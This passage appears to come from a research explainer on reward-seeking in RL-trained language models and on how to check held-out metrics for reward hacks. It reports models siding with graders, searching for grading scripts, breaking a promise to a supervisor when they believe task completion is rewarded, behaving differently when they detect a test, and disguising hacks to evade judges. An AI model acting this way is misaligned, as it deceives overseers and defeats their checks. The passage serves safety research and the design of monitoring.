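A gap near zero means the two parties influence the model about equally, and a large positive gap means the grader influences it much more.

One of the options was a list comprehension, a compact way to build lists in Python. The average gap was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap went from 2 to 15 points.

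These results apply to simple side metrics, because engineers count things like the share of programs that use a certain style. The documents changed that share by giving the models a belief about the grader, even though neither style was rewarded.

In an ordinary training run, the policy would have to learn about a side metric in some other way. It might find the code that calculates the metric, since the o3 checkpoints looked for grading scripts in up to a third of attempts in some evaluations. Engineers should keep that code outside the policy's environment. Hiding the code helps less with a metric as common as answer length, because a capable model could guess that it is being measured.

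### Does reinforcement learning increase reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, how often the models sided with one over the other changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only by using the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise after fine-tuning.

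| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Testing the late checkpoint only when it believed that honesty earned reward would have shown it keeping its promise 91% of the time, which was a poor guide to what it did under the opposite belief. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the gap in behavior between the two beliefs was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

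This is strong evidence about the o3 run, but that is only one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear.

The replication may have failed because Olmo's training didn't encourage reward-seeking, or because the documents didn't change its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training recipe extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. The replication was a course project, but its code, training documents and results are public, so other researchers can check which explanation is right.

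Olmo does seem to become more aware of tests with further training. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, Olmo's outputs mentioned that it might be in an evaluation about twice as often after roughly three more weeks of reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict the failed replication, because a model can recognize a test without behaving differently.

There is some evidence of the same tendency in other companies' models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished environments it could exploit from those it could not. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Meinke goes further and describes reward-seeking as a general feature of current models. That seems premature, because the evidence on how reward-seeking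 changes over training so far comes from one run and one failed replication.

Some metrics measure something that a hack needs, so even a strongly reward-seeking policy can't keep the hack and make those metrics look normal. It may have to give up the hack wherever it expects someone to check them, but normal readings there are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Engineers can look for this by running the same tasks with and without signs of a grader, such as a visible test file, and comparing the side metrics. A large difference would suggest that the policy changes its behavior when it detects a grader. Finding no difference doesn't rule this out, because the policy may have recognized both versions as tests.

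### How often to check a held-out metric

The first step is to test the held-out metric with the planned penalty turned on. Engineers can do this in a short run with a planted hack, measuring the metric's $d'$ at the start and end. A metric that performs well when the reward contains no penalty could fail this test. Aether similarly advises that anyone who relies on a held-out measure should have a reason to believe that training won't degrade it.

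Engineers should also check the metric several times during the real run. In Aether's experiments, measures usually degraded gradually, so a single check at the end could come too late. Suppose $d'$ falls steadily from 3.75 to 1.25 over 200 steps, and engineers always set the threshold to flag 5% of honest answers. The metric would still catch about 93% of hacks at step 50, but only about 35% at step 200.

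Each check needs fresh answers with reliable labels, for instance from hidden tests. Rescoring a fixed collection of old hacks is not enough. An answer from step 20 keeps the same word count, so word counts would still separate the old hacks even after the policy had learned to disguise new ones.

Engineers can calculate $d'$ from fresh labels and then decide whether to set a new threshold or replace the metric. Early in a run, there may be too few hacks to measure $d'$ precisely.

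The more often engineers check the metric, the more often they are tempted to adjust the run until it looks better. How much the metric can influence training depends on what they do with the results. Suppose they make ten checks and may change the run after any of them. If each check shows only "pass" or "fail", there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sequences of results to respond to. If each shows a whole-number percentage, there are about $10^{20}$. But if they use pass/fail checks and agree in advance to continue after every pass and stop at the first failure, there are only 11 possible outcomes.

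Using a held-out metric to decide when to stop a run is safer than using it to tune the run. Restarting after a failure makes the metric somewhat less safe to rely on, because its result influences the next run. Engineers can keep one metric for frequent checks, another for a few planned checks, and a third that nobody looks at until the end.

The metric engineers save for the end should be as different as possible from anything in the reward, because a variant of the trained metric would offer little protection. In Aether's experiments, strategies that evaded a weak judge reading only the answers also worked well when the same judge read the reasoning, and vice versa. Once engineers change training because of the reserved metric's result, they need a new one for the next run.
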